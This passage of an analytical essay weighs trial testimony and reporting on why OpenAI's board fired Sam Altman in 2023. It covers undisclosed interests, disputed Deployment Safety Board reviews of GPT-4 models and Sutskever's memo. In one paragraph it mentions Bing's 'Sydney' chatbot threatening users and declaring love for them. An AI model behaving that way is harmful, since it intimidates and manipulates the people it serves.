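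Toner joined the board in late 2021, around the time the fund began, so her colleagues might have heard something about it before she arrived. That is less likely if the deposition is right that D'Angelo, a director since 2018, had to ask the others how the fund worked.

The remaining disagreement is over whether Altman needed to tell the board. If directors must disclose only what could make them richer, then on OpenAI's account he had nothing to report. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* relies on that account and ends its discussion of the fund with "Overall: shrug", although it acknowledges that the board might have expected to hear about the arrangement. That conclusion gives too little weight to control. When the board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, he owned a $175 million fund that bore OpenAI's name and counted Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, among its backers. The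 board could dismiss Altman, but it is unclear whether it could also take the fund away from him. A board needs to know about such an arrangement whether or not its chief executive profits from it.

The omission was also more serious than the one over ChatGPT. Management had perhaps a few weeks to tell the directors about the chatbot before they could read about it online. Altman controlled the fund for well over a year before the directors found out, and he could have told them in one sentence at any board meeting during that time.

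### "No equity in OpenAI"

Toner's other accusation, that Altman kept claiming to have no financial interest in the company, is harder to check because she may have meant private conversations. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* looked for a public statement in those terms and did not find one. Altman did often say he had no equity, which is a narrower claim.

Altman's best-known statement that he had no equity in OpenAI came at a Senate hearing in May 2023, the same month the fund named him as its manager in the SEC filing. When Senator John Kennedy remarked that he must make a lot of money, Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI."

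Altman's answer was accurate about shares held in his own name but left out an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, which had invested in OpenAI. He confirmed this interest in court, Bloomberg Government reported. Molo suggested that he had misled the Senate, and according to Tech Brew, Altman's lawyers later complained in a brief of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". Tech Brew also wrote that he had told senators he had no stake when "it now appears, he did". But the interest was already known before 2026. The witness whom Rude Vulture quotes could not recall when the board first heard of it but said it had been on OpenAI's website "for as long as I can remember".

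The Startup Fund has little bearing on whether the Senate answer was accurate. The fund bought shares in other companies, so a stake in its profits would have been an interest in Harvey or Speak rather than in OpenAI. Such a stake could still create a conflict of interest, because if Altman stood to gain from a startup's success, he would have a reason to offer it early access to OpenAI's models or a better price. But "no equity in OpenAI" would still be true. Toner's version, that he had no financial interest in the company, would also be true if read strictly, apart from the Y Combinator holding.

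The evidence better supports Toner on the word "independent". According to the same deposition, OpenAI classed Altman as an independent director. The witness found this strange regardless of what he owned, "given his position as CEO". A CEO ordinarily doesn't count as independent, because boards have independent directors so that some of the people judging management are not part of it. After Hurd left in summer 2023, the board had a majority of independent directors only if OpenAI counted Altman, which made four out of six instead of three.

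The directors knew about this classification and could have objected to it at any time. If they accepted it because they believed that Altman had no outside interests connected to OpenAI, learning that he owned the fund might have changed their minds.

### Helion, where the board did know

The board had more information about Altman's interest in Helion, a fusion company. The directors knew of this conflict when they discussed a proposed energy deal with Helion, but the deal still troubled Zilis. She left the board in March 2023, so they must have discussed it before then. Local News Matters (2026), in a courtroom report republished by Piedmont Exedra, adds that Zilis saw the deal as an outlier among those the board had considered. Helion had not yet shown that it could produce fusion energy at scale. Zilis testified that the proposal gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach.

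Altman confirmed under cross-examination that he owned about a third of Helion, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025, according to GeekWire. He said that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion, and he left Helion's board in March 2026. The usual procedure for a conflict of interest is to declare it and stay out of the vote, and Zilis testified that both men did so.

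Her unease is still reasonable. When a director with a financial interest abstains, that director's vote isn't counted, but the others may wonder why the proposal reached them and whether staff would have suggested such a speculative supplier if the chief executive had not owned a third of it. Because the directors knew about the interest, they could ask those questions, demand an outside opinion or vote no, an opportunity they did not have with the Startup Fund.

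Altman evidently understood that a board should know about its directors' interests, and this board knew about his investment in Helion. The simplest explanation for his silence about the Startup Fund is that he saw Helion as a personal investment and the fund as an OpenAI project that happened to be in his name. This would make his silence an error of judgement, and it fits his testimony that he took no money. A less generous explanation is that he had to declare Helion because the board was about to vote on a contract with it, whereas nobody was going to ask the board to vote on the fund. The public evidence does not rule out either explanation.

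### A private promise to resign

The directors also learned late about an agreement over Altman's job. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 that Altman had secretly agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that he would become chief executive and, in return, would resign if the other two thought it necessary. Mowshowitz quotes the passage and the replies in *OpenAI #16*. All three men confirmed that the agreement existed. Brockman called it informal and said that Altman had volunteered, over the other two's objections, to step down if they both asked. He described the gesture as "purely altruistic". Altman disputed that he had made the agreement in exchange for the title and said he took the job only because he was asked to.

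Farrow and Marantz wrote that the board was alarmed to find that Altman had "essentially appointed his own shadow board". This overstates the power of an informal promise, since the directors could still dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023 without Brockman's support. Sutskever could not have invoked the agreement alone, and he took his complaints to the independent directors instead.

Choosing and removing the chief executive was the board's most important job, and Altman had made a private promise about it to two of his subordinates, who also sat on the board. If an outside director asked either of them how Altman was doing, the answer came from someone who believed that he and one colleague could remove Altman without going to the board.

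## What was the board told about safety reviews of GPT-4 models?

The directors could not test OpenAI's models themselves, so they relied on what managers told them about the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to judge whether the company was releasing models safely. OpenAI and Microsoft used the DSB to review potentially risky models before release. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes an excerpt from McCauley's deposition in which she confirmed six incidents as reasons for firing Altman, three of them involving DSB reviews.

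Press accounts tend to merge these three incidents. Witnesses and reporters add to the confusion by using "board" for both the DSB and the directors. The DSB ruled on models and had no say over who ran OpenAI.

| Incident | Date | Complaint against Altman | Whom he told, or failed to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three enhancements to GPT-4 | Winter 2022 | He said the DSB had approved all three, when it had approved one | The directors |
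| India release | 2022 | He did not mention that Microsoft had released an early GPT-4 model before the DSB approved it | The directors |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | He misreported the legal department's view on whether the model needed a DSB review | Murati and, by one account, the directors |

### How the DSB worked

Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the DSB's procedures in 2021, before any regulation required them to. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model above these had to go to the DSB before it was first released or used in another product. Staff wrote detailed documents for the DSB on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. Where appropriate, these covered evaluations by outsiders and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

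Approval meant permission to deploy. Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and is now its chief strategy officer, told a group of senators in July 2024 that the DSB would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) quoted that line in a letter to Altman the following month and asked: "What is that threshold? What is the decision process for this Board?" They also requested a chart of who could veto a release and who could overrule a veto. Both were following OpenAI closely, but evidently could not answer those questions from public information three years after the DSB began work.

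Microsoft's paper does not name the DSB's members, so it is unclear whether Altman was one of them. If he was, he should have known firsthand what it had approved. Otherwise, he was passing on what colleagues had told him, which makes an honest mistake more plausible.

Microsoft ran its own safety review after the DSB's. The DSB looked mainly at the model, while Microsoft looked at the finished product, such as a search engine, to which engineers could add filters and other protections. A model that reached users without DSB approval may therefore still have had some testing.

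Toner testified that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to the courtroom notes of Robertson and colleagues, which implies that the early reviews were careless. Two of the three disputed incidents date from 2022, when the DSB was about a year old. If approvals were informal then, managers could more easily have lost track of what the DSB had decided. This is a weaker excuse for the GPT-4 Turbo incident a year later. Toner was still worried about the DSB's "fragility" when she gave her deposition in 2025, Piedmont Exedra reported. She may have meant that it depended on an agreement between two companies, with no regulator to enforce it.

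### The three enhancements

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises Hagey's reporting, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

"Winter 2022" almost certainly means the end of that year. In a part of her deposition that Heath published, Toner recalled that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022, and OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The directors therefore knew about GPT-4 well before the public did, and the muddled trial report is wrong to suggest that its release surprised them.

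The date also affects who could confirm the story, because the board still had six outside directors at the end of 2022, any of whom could have heard Altman's statement. Zilis testified at the trial that the ChatGPT launch and the Helion proposal had worried her, but there is no mention of the enhancements in the courtroom reports of her testimony.

McCauley is the witness who has confirmed this incident under oath. A lawyer asked whether one of the reasons for the firing was Altman's representation that the DSB had approved all three, and she answered, "Yes, that was a factor." She was a director at the time, so she could testify firsthand to what Altman told the board, but she only agreed to the lawyer's description. The lawyer also left out the most important part, that the DSB had not approved two of the three. The evidence for that is Hagey's account of what Toner found out.

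If Toner was right, Altman told the directors something false about a safety review. That makes the enhancements a stronger example of the board's public complaint than the ChatGPT launch or the Startup Fund, where the directors mainly objected to his silence. A false assurance can also damage oversight more than silence, because directors who have heard nothing about a review may ask about it, but they have little reason to check once the chief executive has told them that the DSB approved a feature. Toner did check, and by her account the DSB had not approved two of the three enhancements.

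Altman may still have believed what he said. The DSB might have been about to approve the other two enhancements, or have approved them on conditions that nobody had yet met, or a subordinate might have given him the wrong answer. A message warning him before the meeting that two approvals were outstanding would rule out most of these explanations, but no such message has been reported. It would also help to know whether he quickly told the other directors he had been wrong once Toner found the error, as one would expect after an honest mistake.

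None of these accounts says that OpenAI gave users the two unapproved enhancements. If it held them back until the DSB approved them, the public faced no added risk. The directors would still have been wrong about how far the review had progressed, while OpenAI was preparing its most capable model for release.

### The India release

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 in a new version of Bing, before the DSB had approved the model. Warren and Trahan, relying on reporting in *The New York Times*, wrote that Microsoft at first denied this but reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and reporters pursued the story.

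The release is the best-established fact in any of the three incidents because Microsoft admitted it. Microsoft ran the test and had good reason to keep denying it, so the evidence doesn't depend on the memories of directors who had fallen out with Altman. The release also broke the rule as Microsoft described it in 2023, which required a review before a model's first release.

In a *New Yorker* passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Farrow and Marantz described how the news reached the board. As McCauley was leaving a meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing the directors. The passage imprecisely calls the product "an early version of ChatGPT". Microsoft was testing Bing, and the lawyer who questioned McCauley called it "a GPT-4 test".

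McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's failure to disclose the release was one of the reasons for firing him. She knew first-hand that he had not disclosed it because she was one of the people he was briefing. She knew of the release itself only from the employee, but Microsoft later admitted it. Piedmont Exedra reported that Toner also testified that she had learned Microsoft had released a version without DSB approval.

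It is less clear what Altman knew at the time, and he could have withheld the news only if he had already heard it. At least one OpenAI employee evidently knew enough to call it a breach. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, told Farrow and Marantz, "It just was kind of completely ignored." He may have meant that Microsoft ignored the required review, or that OpenAI's managers ignored the breach once they knew of it. If he meant the managers, Altman probably knew. No reported message or meeting note shows when he found out.

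The breach was also Microsoft's rather than OpenAI's, which might explain why Altman did not think to report it. But over the following months the directors were considering the $10 billion Microsoft agreement, which they voted on before Zilis left in March 2023. They would have wanted to know, when deciding whether to give Microsoft more access to OpenAI's models, that it had just released one without the review both companies had promised. McCauley heard about the breach by chance from an employee, but the published accounts do not date that conversation precisely enough to establish whether it came before the vote.

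The companies' later public statements did not give a full account. In its 2023 paper, Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the DSB process. This was true of the finished model, but the passage does not mention the earlier test in India, so a reader would naturally assume that the review came before anyone outside the companies used GPT-4. Microsoft also presented Bing's chatbot as an example of careful, gradual release.

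Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told the jury that the model in India posed little risk but that the precedent mattered, TechCrunch reported. The precedent does matter, because if the companies can skip a review when a model seems harmless, someone has to judge it harmless before anyone has reviewed it. This would be most dangerous with a later, more capable model, because the people in a hurry to release it would be making that judgement.

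Mowshowitz thinks the test did lasting damage by putting the idea of "Sydney" into the data on which developers train AI models. Sydney was the internal name of Bing's chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for threatening users and declaring its love for them. Text about those conversations spread across the internet, and later models learned from it. But most of that text came from Bing's public launch in 2023, not from the Indian test, and Mowshowitz offers no evidence in that passage that the test caused the effect. Campbell's lower estimate of the risk is more convincing.

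### What Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board fired Altman. It was a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle much longer texts. The DSB had already reviewed GPT-4, so people at OpenAI could reasonably have asked whether the new version needed its own review.

Murati gave the fullest account of what followed, in a video deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the DSB. She checked with Kwon and found that what he and Altman were saying was "not the same thing". When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered, "No." She made sure that the model went through the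 DSB, to be safe.

Peters does not name the model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* says that *The New Yorker* identified it as GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025 is better evidence for this, and a long extract is online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. In it, Eddy, the OpenAI lawyer, questioned him about a section of his memo headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" and called the episode "the Turbo matter".

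Murati had first-hand knowledge of both conversations. She runs a competitor to OpenAI, but she did not consistently oppose Altman. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing. She called her criticism of him "completely management related". *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that when a lawyer asked whether by autumn 2023 she had found him candid, truthful and honest, she replied "not always" after a very long pause.

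She also testified to a wider concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She caught a discrepancy over GPT-4 Turbo because she went to the person whose opinion Altman had cited.

#### Did the DSB review the model?

Accounts conflict on whether the review took place. Peters reported that Murati said she made sure it did. Piedmont Exedra reported from Toner's deposition that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a DSB review. Both articles paraphrase the witness on this point without quoting her.

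Murati's version deserves more weight because she was the chief technology officer and was describing something she did herself, while Toner worked outside the company and relied on what others told her. The Piedmont Exedra article also confuses ChatGPT with GPT-4 elsewhere, so its paraphrase of technical testimony should be read with some caution.

Toner may have been sincere but mistaken. At least some of the directors' evidence was screenshots, which Sutskever said he got from Murati and put into his memo. Screenshots of a disagreement about whether a model needs a review would not necessarily show what happened afterwards. Both women may also have been right, if the DSB did not look at the model until after OpenAI had announced it. The date of the DSB's decision would show whether that happened, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have published it.

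Sutskever said "I don't know" when Eddy asked him whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. Eddy then asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. Sutskever replied, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it", and said that at the time he had thought he knew, from second-hand information. He said he had since learned no facts that changed his view of the episode, but had learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters. He called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

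These answers weaken Sutskever's memo as evidence about Turbo, but they don't contradict Murati. Sutskever repeated Murati's account because he believed her, so his memo and her testimony count as one source. McCauley's evidence also originates with Murati. When the lawyer asked McCauley about Altman misrepresenting the legal department's view, she said yes, "we saw screenshots to that effect."

At the trial, Musk's lawyers treated the missing review as a claim that still had to be proved. Molo asked the governance expert David Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without one. Schizer's view that no board could accept such conduct depends on that assumption, so it isn't evidence of whether the DSB reviewed the model.

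#### Did Altman tell the directors as well?

Piedmont Exedra reported that Altman "told the board" GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review. No other account of the testimony says he told the board this. Murati testified that he said it to her, and the heading in Sutskever's memo also names her as the person he lied to. The lawyer who questioned McCauley did not specify whom Altman had misled, and McCauley referred to screenshots in her answer, which suggests he had not said it to her directly. A day after its report on Toner, Piedmont Exedra wrote that Molo claimed Altman had falsely told "others" that the model needed no review.

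On the present evidence, Altman probably misinformed Murati, and the directors found out later. The board's public complaint was about his communications with the board, which did not include what he told Murati. But what he told her was still relevant to the directors' decision, because they relied on her and other senior managers for much of what they knew about safety. If Murati had believed Altman and not checked with Kwon, she could have passed the same mistake on to the directors.

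#### Was it a lie?

Murati swore that Altman's statement was untrue as she understood it. Showing that he lied would also require knowing what Kwon had told him. Kwon might have given a qualified answer, perhaps that GPT-4 Turbo fell outside the rules unless its abilities had changed, and Altman might have missed the qualification. Altman might also have spoken to a different lawyer, since Peters reports that he cited the legal department and Murati checked only with Kwon. But Sutskever's memo describes the false statement, in a heading, as one about Kwon's own opinion, which makes it less likely that Altman spoke to a different lawyer.

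Trial reports contain no account from Kwon of what he advised, or from Altman of what he had heard. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility in cross-examination, but in the courtroom coverage he answers in general terms about his honesty. OpenAI's position on Turbo has to be inferred from Eddy's questions to Sutskever. She asked whether Kwon had really been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, whether the model had gone through the DSB and whether Altman had opposed that. She seemed to be suggesting that Kwon was not upset, that the review took place and that Altman had not tried to stop it, but Sutskever could not confirm any of this.

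Altman could have been right that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review, even if he was wrong about what the lawyers had said. That depended on the capability thresholds, which the companies had not made public. Harrison Dupré described Altman as claiming that lawyers had cleared the model to "bypass" the DSB, but a model below the threshold would have had no review to bypass. Murati's complaint was valid either way, because she was responsible for the technology and needed to know what the company's lawyers thought so that she could decide whether to ask for a review anyway. She eventually asked for one.

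### Candour without evidence of harm

The three incidents are much stronger evidence about Altman's reliability as a source of information than about the danger of OpenAI's models. No witness is reported to have said that anyone was harmed because a model skipped a review. DSB approval would not have proved a model safe either, and Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test for safety. Approval showed the directors only that people at two companies had examined the risks, recorded their findings and agreed to go ahead. But the directors had few other ways to judge whether OpenAI was following its own safety procedures, and Altman twice left them with a wrong or incomplete picture of those procedures in 2022.

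OpenAI's public replies have mostly been about safety. Taylor's point that the firing was not about product safety can be true even if Altman misinformed the directors about safety reviews, because they could have been satisfied with the models but unable to trust him. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework. These points are a fair response to Musk, who presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, but they do not address whether the DSB had approved three enhancements or one.

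Campbell's testimony is also limited. She spoke as a safety specialist and was not reported to have attended the meetings at which Altman briefed the directors, so she cannot confirm what he left out. Piedmont Exedra reported that she also worried that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

The nonprofit's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed, and McCauley testified that "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". On that view, the low risk of the model in India was not reassuring. The directors had learned that one assurance was mistaken because Toner looked into it, and learned of an unreported breach because an employee happened to mention it to McCauley as she left a meeting. The reports of their testimony do not mention any arrangement for the DSB to send its decisions directly to the directors,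 which would have let them check both matters without going through Altman.

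## How did the directors find out what they had not been told?

Until autumn 2023, the outside directors learned by accident much of what they had not been told, for example through the employee's question to McCauley about India and the talk at a party about the Startup Fund.

Directors are more likely to hear such things if they spend time at the company, and these directors seldom did. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he saw McCauley at OpenAI about as often as there were board meetings. He believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time, and he didn't think she came to every meeting in person. Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, probably asked about this to make the two women look disengaged, but Sutskever's answers also suggest that they had few chances to hear from staff informally.

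### Sutskever's call and Murati's complaints

In late September 2023, Sutskever emailed Toner asking if she could talk the next day. They rarely spoke outside board meetings. On the phone, he hesitated for some time before telling her, "You should talk to Mira more," according to a passage of Hagey's reporting that lennxa reproduced in *The Real Story Behind Sam Altman’s Firing From OpenAI*. Toner testified that the process leading to the firing began when Sutskever contacted her, Robertson and colleagues reported.

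The directors' difficulties with Altman had begun earlier. Toner said on the TED podcast that they had already been trying to set up better structures and processes for the board. In October, two executives began telling them about experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. According to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said the two used the phrase "psychological abuse", thought Altman was the wrong person to lead the company and saw no point in giving him feedback. They also sent screenshots and other documents. Toner did not name them on the podcast, but later testimony suggests they were Murati and Sutskever.

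Sutskever, who was himself a director, testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. During that time he kept what he knew from the outside directors because he did not think he could win a vote. He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which he thought happened after several directors left in quick succession.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he collected the screenshots after the independent directors asked for them. He said he had thought about removing Altman for a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not seemed feasible. The deposition does not support Reuters' report from the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman.

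Those directors later told Sutskever they had worried that he was testing their loyalty on Altman's behalf, according to *Trial by Fire*, a Futurism article about Hagey's book. That may be one reason they wanted documents as well as his account.

Murati's complaints also went back at least a year, and she seems to have taken them to Altman first. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated 30 September 2022 that listed her criticisms of his management, which she apparently shared with him. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was causing chaos, and that staff kept having to change priorities. She also asked Altman to bring his concerns directly to her so that she would not hear about them from others. The document makes it hard to argue that she invented her grievances for the 2023 dispute,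 but it is about how Altman ran the company and is little help in judging whether he was honest with the board.

Another of Murati's complaints does concern the board. According to Hagey's account, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, after Murati criticised Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the directors. If this account is accurate, Altman pressured a senior executive not to talk to the people who supervised him, which is more serious than forgetting to mention a product launch. There could be a more ordinary explanation, since companies often bring in human resources when an executive and her boss fall out. The head of human resources could have told the directors which explanation was right.

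### The 52-page memo

Sutskever wrote his memo because the independent directors wanted something to support what he had been telling them. He thought D'Angelo had most likely asked him whether he had screenshots, though all three directors might have asked together, and he could not remember when. By then he had told them that he thought Altman lied. He testified that he wanted them to know about Altman's conduct and that he considered "termination" the appropriate response. The memo was therefore a case against Altman, and the directors knew that when they asked for it.

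Sutskever wrote on the first page of his memo that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs" and setting them against each other. Lawyers questioned Sutskever about several parts of the memo, and his answers show where much of it came from.

| Part of the memo | What Sutskever alleged | His source |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's departure from Y Combinator | The incubator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, a senior OpenAI executive |
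| "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" | Altman misreported what Kwon had said about a safety review | Murati, including all the screenshots |
| "Pitting People Against Each Other" | Altman set Daniela Amodei, then an OpenAI executive, against Murati | Murati |
| The dispute over Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher | Altman told Pachocki and Sutskever conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever's own experience, at least in part |
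| "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" | Altman retaliated after Murati criticised him | Murati, including a screenshot of her review of Altman |

The Y Combinator claim is the weakest of these. Lightcap told Murati, who told Sutskever, who passed it to the directors without checking with Lightcap. It is unclear how Lightcap knew. Sutskever added that Brockman had been "essentially fired" from Stripe, a payments company, which he had also heard from Murati. When Eddy asked why he had not checked with Brockman, Sutskever answered, "It didn't occur to me."

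Sutskever had stronger evidence about Pachocki, because Altman had made some of the conflicting statements to Sutskever himself. By Hagey's account, Altman promised each man that he could direct OpenAI's research, and the company lost months of work as a result. But Sutskever was involved in the dispute and had a personal reason to be angry. A chief executive may make such promises to deceive two colleagues, or because he can't bring himself to disappoint either of them. Robertson and colleagues reported Murati's testimony that Altman told people what they wanted to hear, which fits the second, milder explanation.

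At least one of the complaints was about indecision and had little to do with honesty, although Sutskever put it in a section on pitting people against each other. Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother, who later co-founded the rival Anthropic with her, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those conditions, and thought he should have rejected them outright.

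Sutskever testified that "most or all" of his screenshots came from Murati. They included text messages between Altman and Brockman, and it is not clear how she got them. Screenshots are better evidence than memories of a conversation because they preserve the words people used. But the person who takes a screenshot chooses how much of the conversation to show, and Murati had also supplied most of the accusations.

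Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, in an email set to disappear, because he was worried about leaks. He left Altman out because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." A disappearing email is a poor way to give directors evidence, since they may need to reread it, compare it with other accounts or show it to a lawyer. Copies of the memo survived, and Musk's lawyers used one as an exhibit.

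Sutskever also sent the board a separate, similar memo criticising Brockman. His lawyers had a copy when he gave his deposition on 1 October 2025 but had not given it to Musk's lawyers. At the end of the session, the two legal teams argued about whether Musk's lawyers had ever asked for it.

The best figure for the length of the Altman memo alone is 52 pages, which Musk's lawyer Molo gave and Sutskever accepted. The page numbers the lawyers read out are consistent with it. The second page was numbered 529, and the highest number mentioned was 570, which would be the 43rd page. Some later reporting gives a figure of about seventy pages, which may include the Brockman memo. That memo would then be about 18 pages long, but the deposition does not give its length. Counts may also differ because other people's papers are in circulation. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over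 Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) mentions memos by Dario Amodei alongside Sutskever's.

Sutskever's first accusation was about how Altman treated his executives, so it supported the board's public complaint only indirectly, by making the directors more confident that Altman's behavior toward them was part of a wider habit.

### Toner's paper and McCauley's supposed opinion

In October 2023, during these conversations, Toner published the paper that led to her quarrel with Altman. She and her colleagues wrote it for policymakers, and it seemed more favourable to Anthropic than to OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was then investigating OpenAI's use of data, so Altman had some reason to be annoyed that one of its own directors was adding to the criticism.

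Sutskever was annoyed too. He testified that he thought it was a strange thing for Toner to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He and Altman discussed whether to ask her to leave, and he supported the idea at least at one point. So people other than Altman thought Toner should answer for what she had done, and it would not have been improper for Altman to raise it openly with the whole board.

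The accusation against Altman concerns how he tried to get Toner off the board. Hagey reported that he told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave because of the paper, and that McCauley had not said this. McCauley's opinion mattered because there were only six directors. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all wanted Toner gone, McCauley would have given them a majority. Sutskever might also have been more willing to agree if he thought one of Toner's closest allies no longer supported her.

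Toner made a similar accusation on the podcast without naming McCauley. She said that after the paper came out, Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board. She also said that the paper's contents had nothing to do with the firing and that the episode came in late October, when the directors were already talking seriously about removing him. Sutskever had called her in late September, before the paper came out, so the quarrel can't have started the process, though it could have made her more determined.

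If Altman told one director what another supposedly thought, the two could find out whether it was true by talking to each other. By late October, Sutskever and the independent directors were talking without him, and any of them could ask McCauley what she had said. This made the claim much easier to check than most of the accusations in the memo.

If Hagey's account is right, the episode is also one of the best examples of what the board complained about in public, because Altman gave a director false information about the board's own business. Mowshowitz thinks it was enough to justify firing Altman even without the other incidents. The public evidence is too thin to support that judgement. Altman and Sutskever are best placed to testify to what Altman said, but when Eddy asked Sutskever about his discussion with Altman of Toner's future, Sutskever replied, "I don't remember the specifics."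 Press reports of McCauley's testimony do not mention the episode.

In May 2026 Altman told the court that he disagreed with the testimony portraying him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported. He also spoke of misunderstandings between himself and the board, but the coverage includes no explanation from him of what he told Sutskever about McCauley. McCauley may have criticised the paper, and Altman may have taken this, or chosen to take it, as support for Toner's departure. That would still be a careless way to report a colleague's view on whether to remove a director, though less damning than inventing it.

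### How much did the directors check?

In his memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to two OpenAI employees, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and named a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. He also wrote that Diane Yoon had been present at meetings between Murati and Altman. He had not spoken to Yoon, Lightcap or Kwon. As far as he knew, no other director had spoken to Welinder, and he did not know whether anyone had contacted McGrew or Ryder. He could not recall the directors discussing whether to interview the people he had named.

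It seems unlikely that any of the independent directors made inquiries without telling him, because Toner said they told "essentially almost no one" beforehand except their lawyers.

This was a serious gap, because Yoon could have described the meetings with Murati, and Kwon could have quickly explained what he had said about GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever told Eddy that he "fully believed" Murati, but a careful investigator who believed a witness would still want to talk to the other people present, if only because the accused person's defenders were bound to do so later.

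The independent directors had more evidence than Sutskever's memo. They had spoken to executives themselves, so they could question Murati about what she had seen. They also knew from their own experience, not from Murati, that Altman had not told them about the Startup Fund or the India release. Sutskever's reliance on second-hand knowledge weakens much of the memo, but not the directors' own complaints.

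Many of the memo's other accusations, like the one about GPT-4 Turbo, come from Murati alone, no matter how many people repeated them. Semafor, summarising *The New Yorker*, reported that some directors saw the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted. The memos were good grounds for an inquiry and included some direct evidence on the Pachocki dispute, but they were not proof, because their author had checked so little of the content.

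The directors did not ask around because the people they needed to interview worked for Altman, and any of them might have told him. Toner said it was clear to all four directors that if Altman had any inkling of their plans, he would do everything in his power to undermine the board before it could act. Sutskever feared the same. They were right to expect resistance. Within days of the firing, Altman organised his return with the help of Microsoft and most of the staff.

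Secrecy explains why the directors did not interview half the executive team in October, but it is a less convincing reason for not questioning Altman himself. They presumably saw no use in asking for another of what Toner called his innocuous explanations. But an innocuous explanation can be true, and the directors could not judge his without hearing it. They could have put the charges to him on 17 November, when there was no longer a secret to protect, but Altman testified that they declined to explain.

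The directors also had a reasonable argument for relying on a pattern. Toner said that the chief executive was the directors' "main source of information about the company", and that a board that could not trust his word was in an impossible position. If they had caught him giving them wrong or incomplete information on several important matters, they could decide that they could no longer work with him without proving each accusation as a prosecutor would or establishing his motive each time.

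This argument is strongest for the incidents the directors had experienced themselves. Each unrelated case of a chief executive failing to inform his board makes an innocent explanation less likely. Several stories from one unhappy executive are much weaker evidence, because if she was mistaken or unfair about Altman, the same mistake could affect all of them. The directors had enough evidence to lose confidence in Altman, but they had not done enough work to be sure of most of the accusations in the memo. They could have defended their decision more easily if they had kept their grounds for losing confidence separate from those accusations.

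Sutskever told Eddy that the process "was rushed", which he blamed on the board's inexperience "in board matters". Toner remembered the directors talking it over "very intensively over the course of several weeks". Both descriptions can be accurate, because in the roughly seven weeks between Sutskever's call and the vote on 16 November, the directors discussed Altman at length but investigated him very little. The WilmerHale review later also criticised the process.

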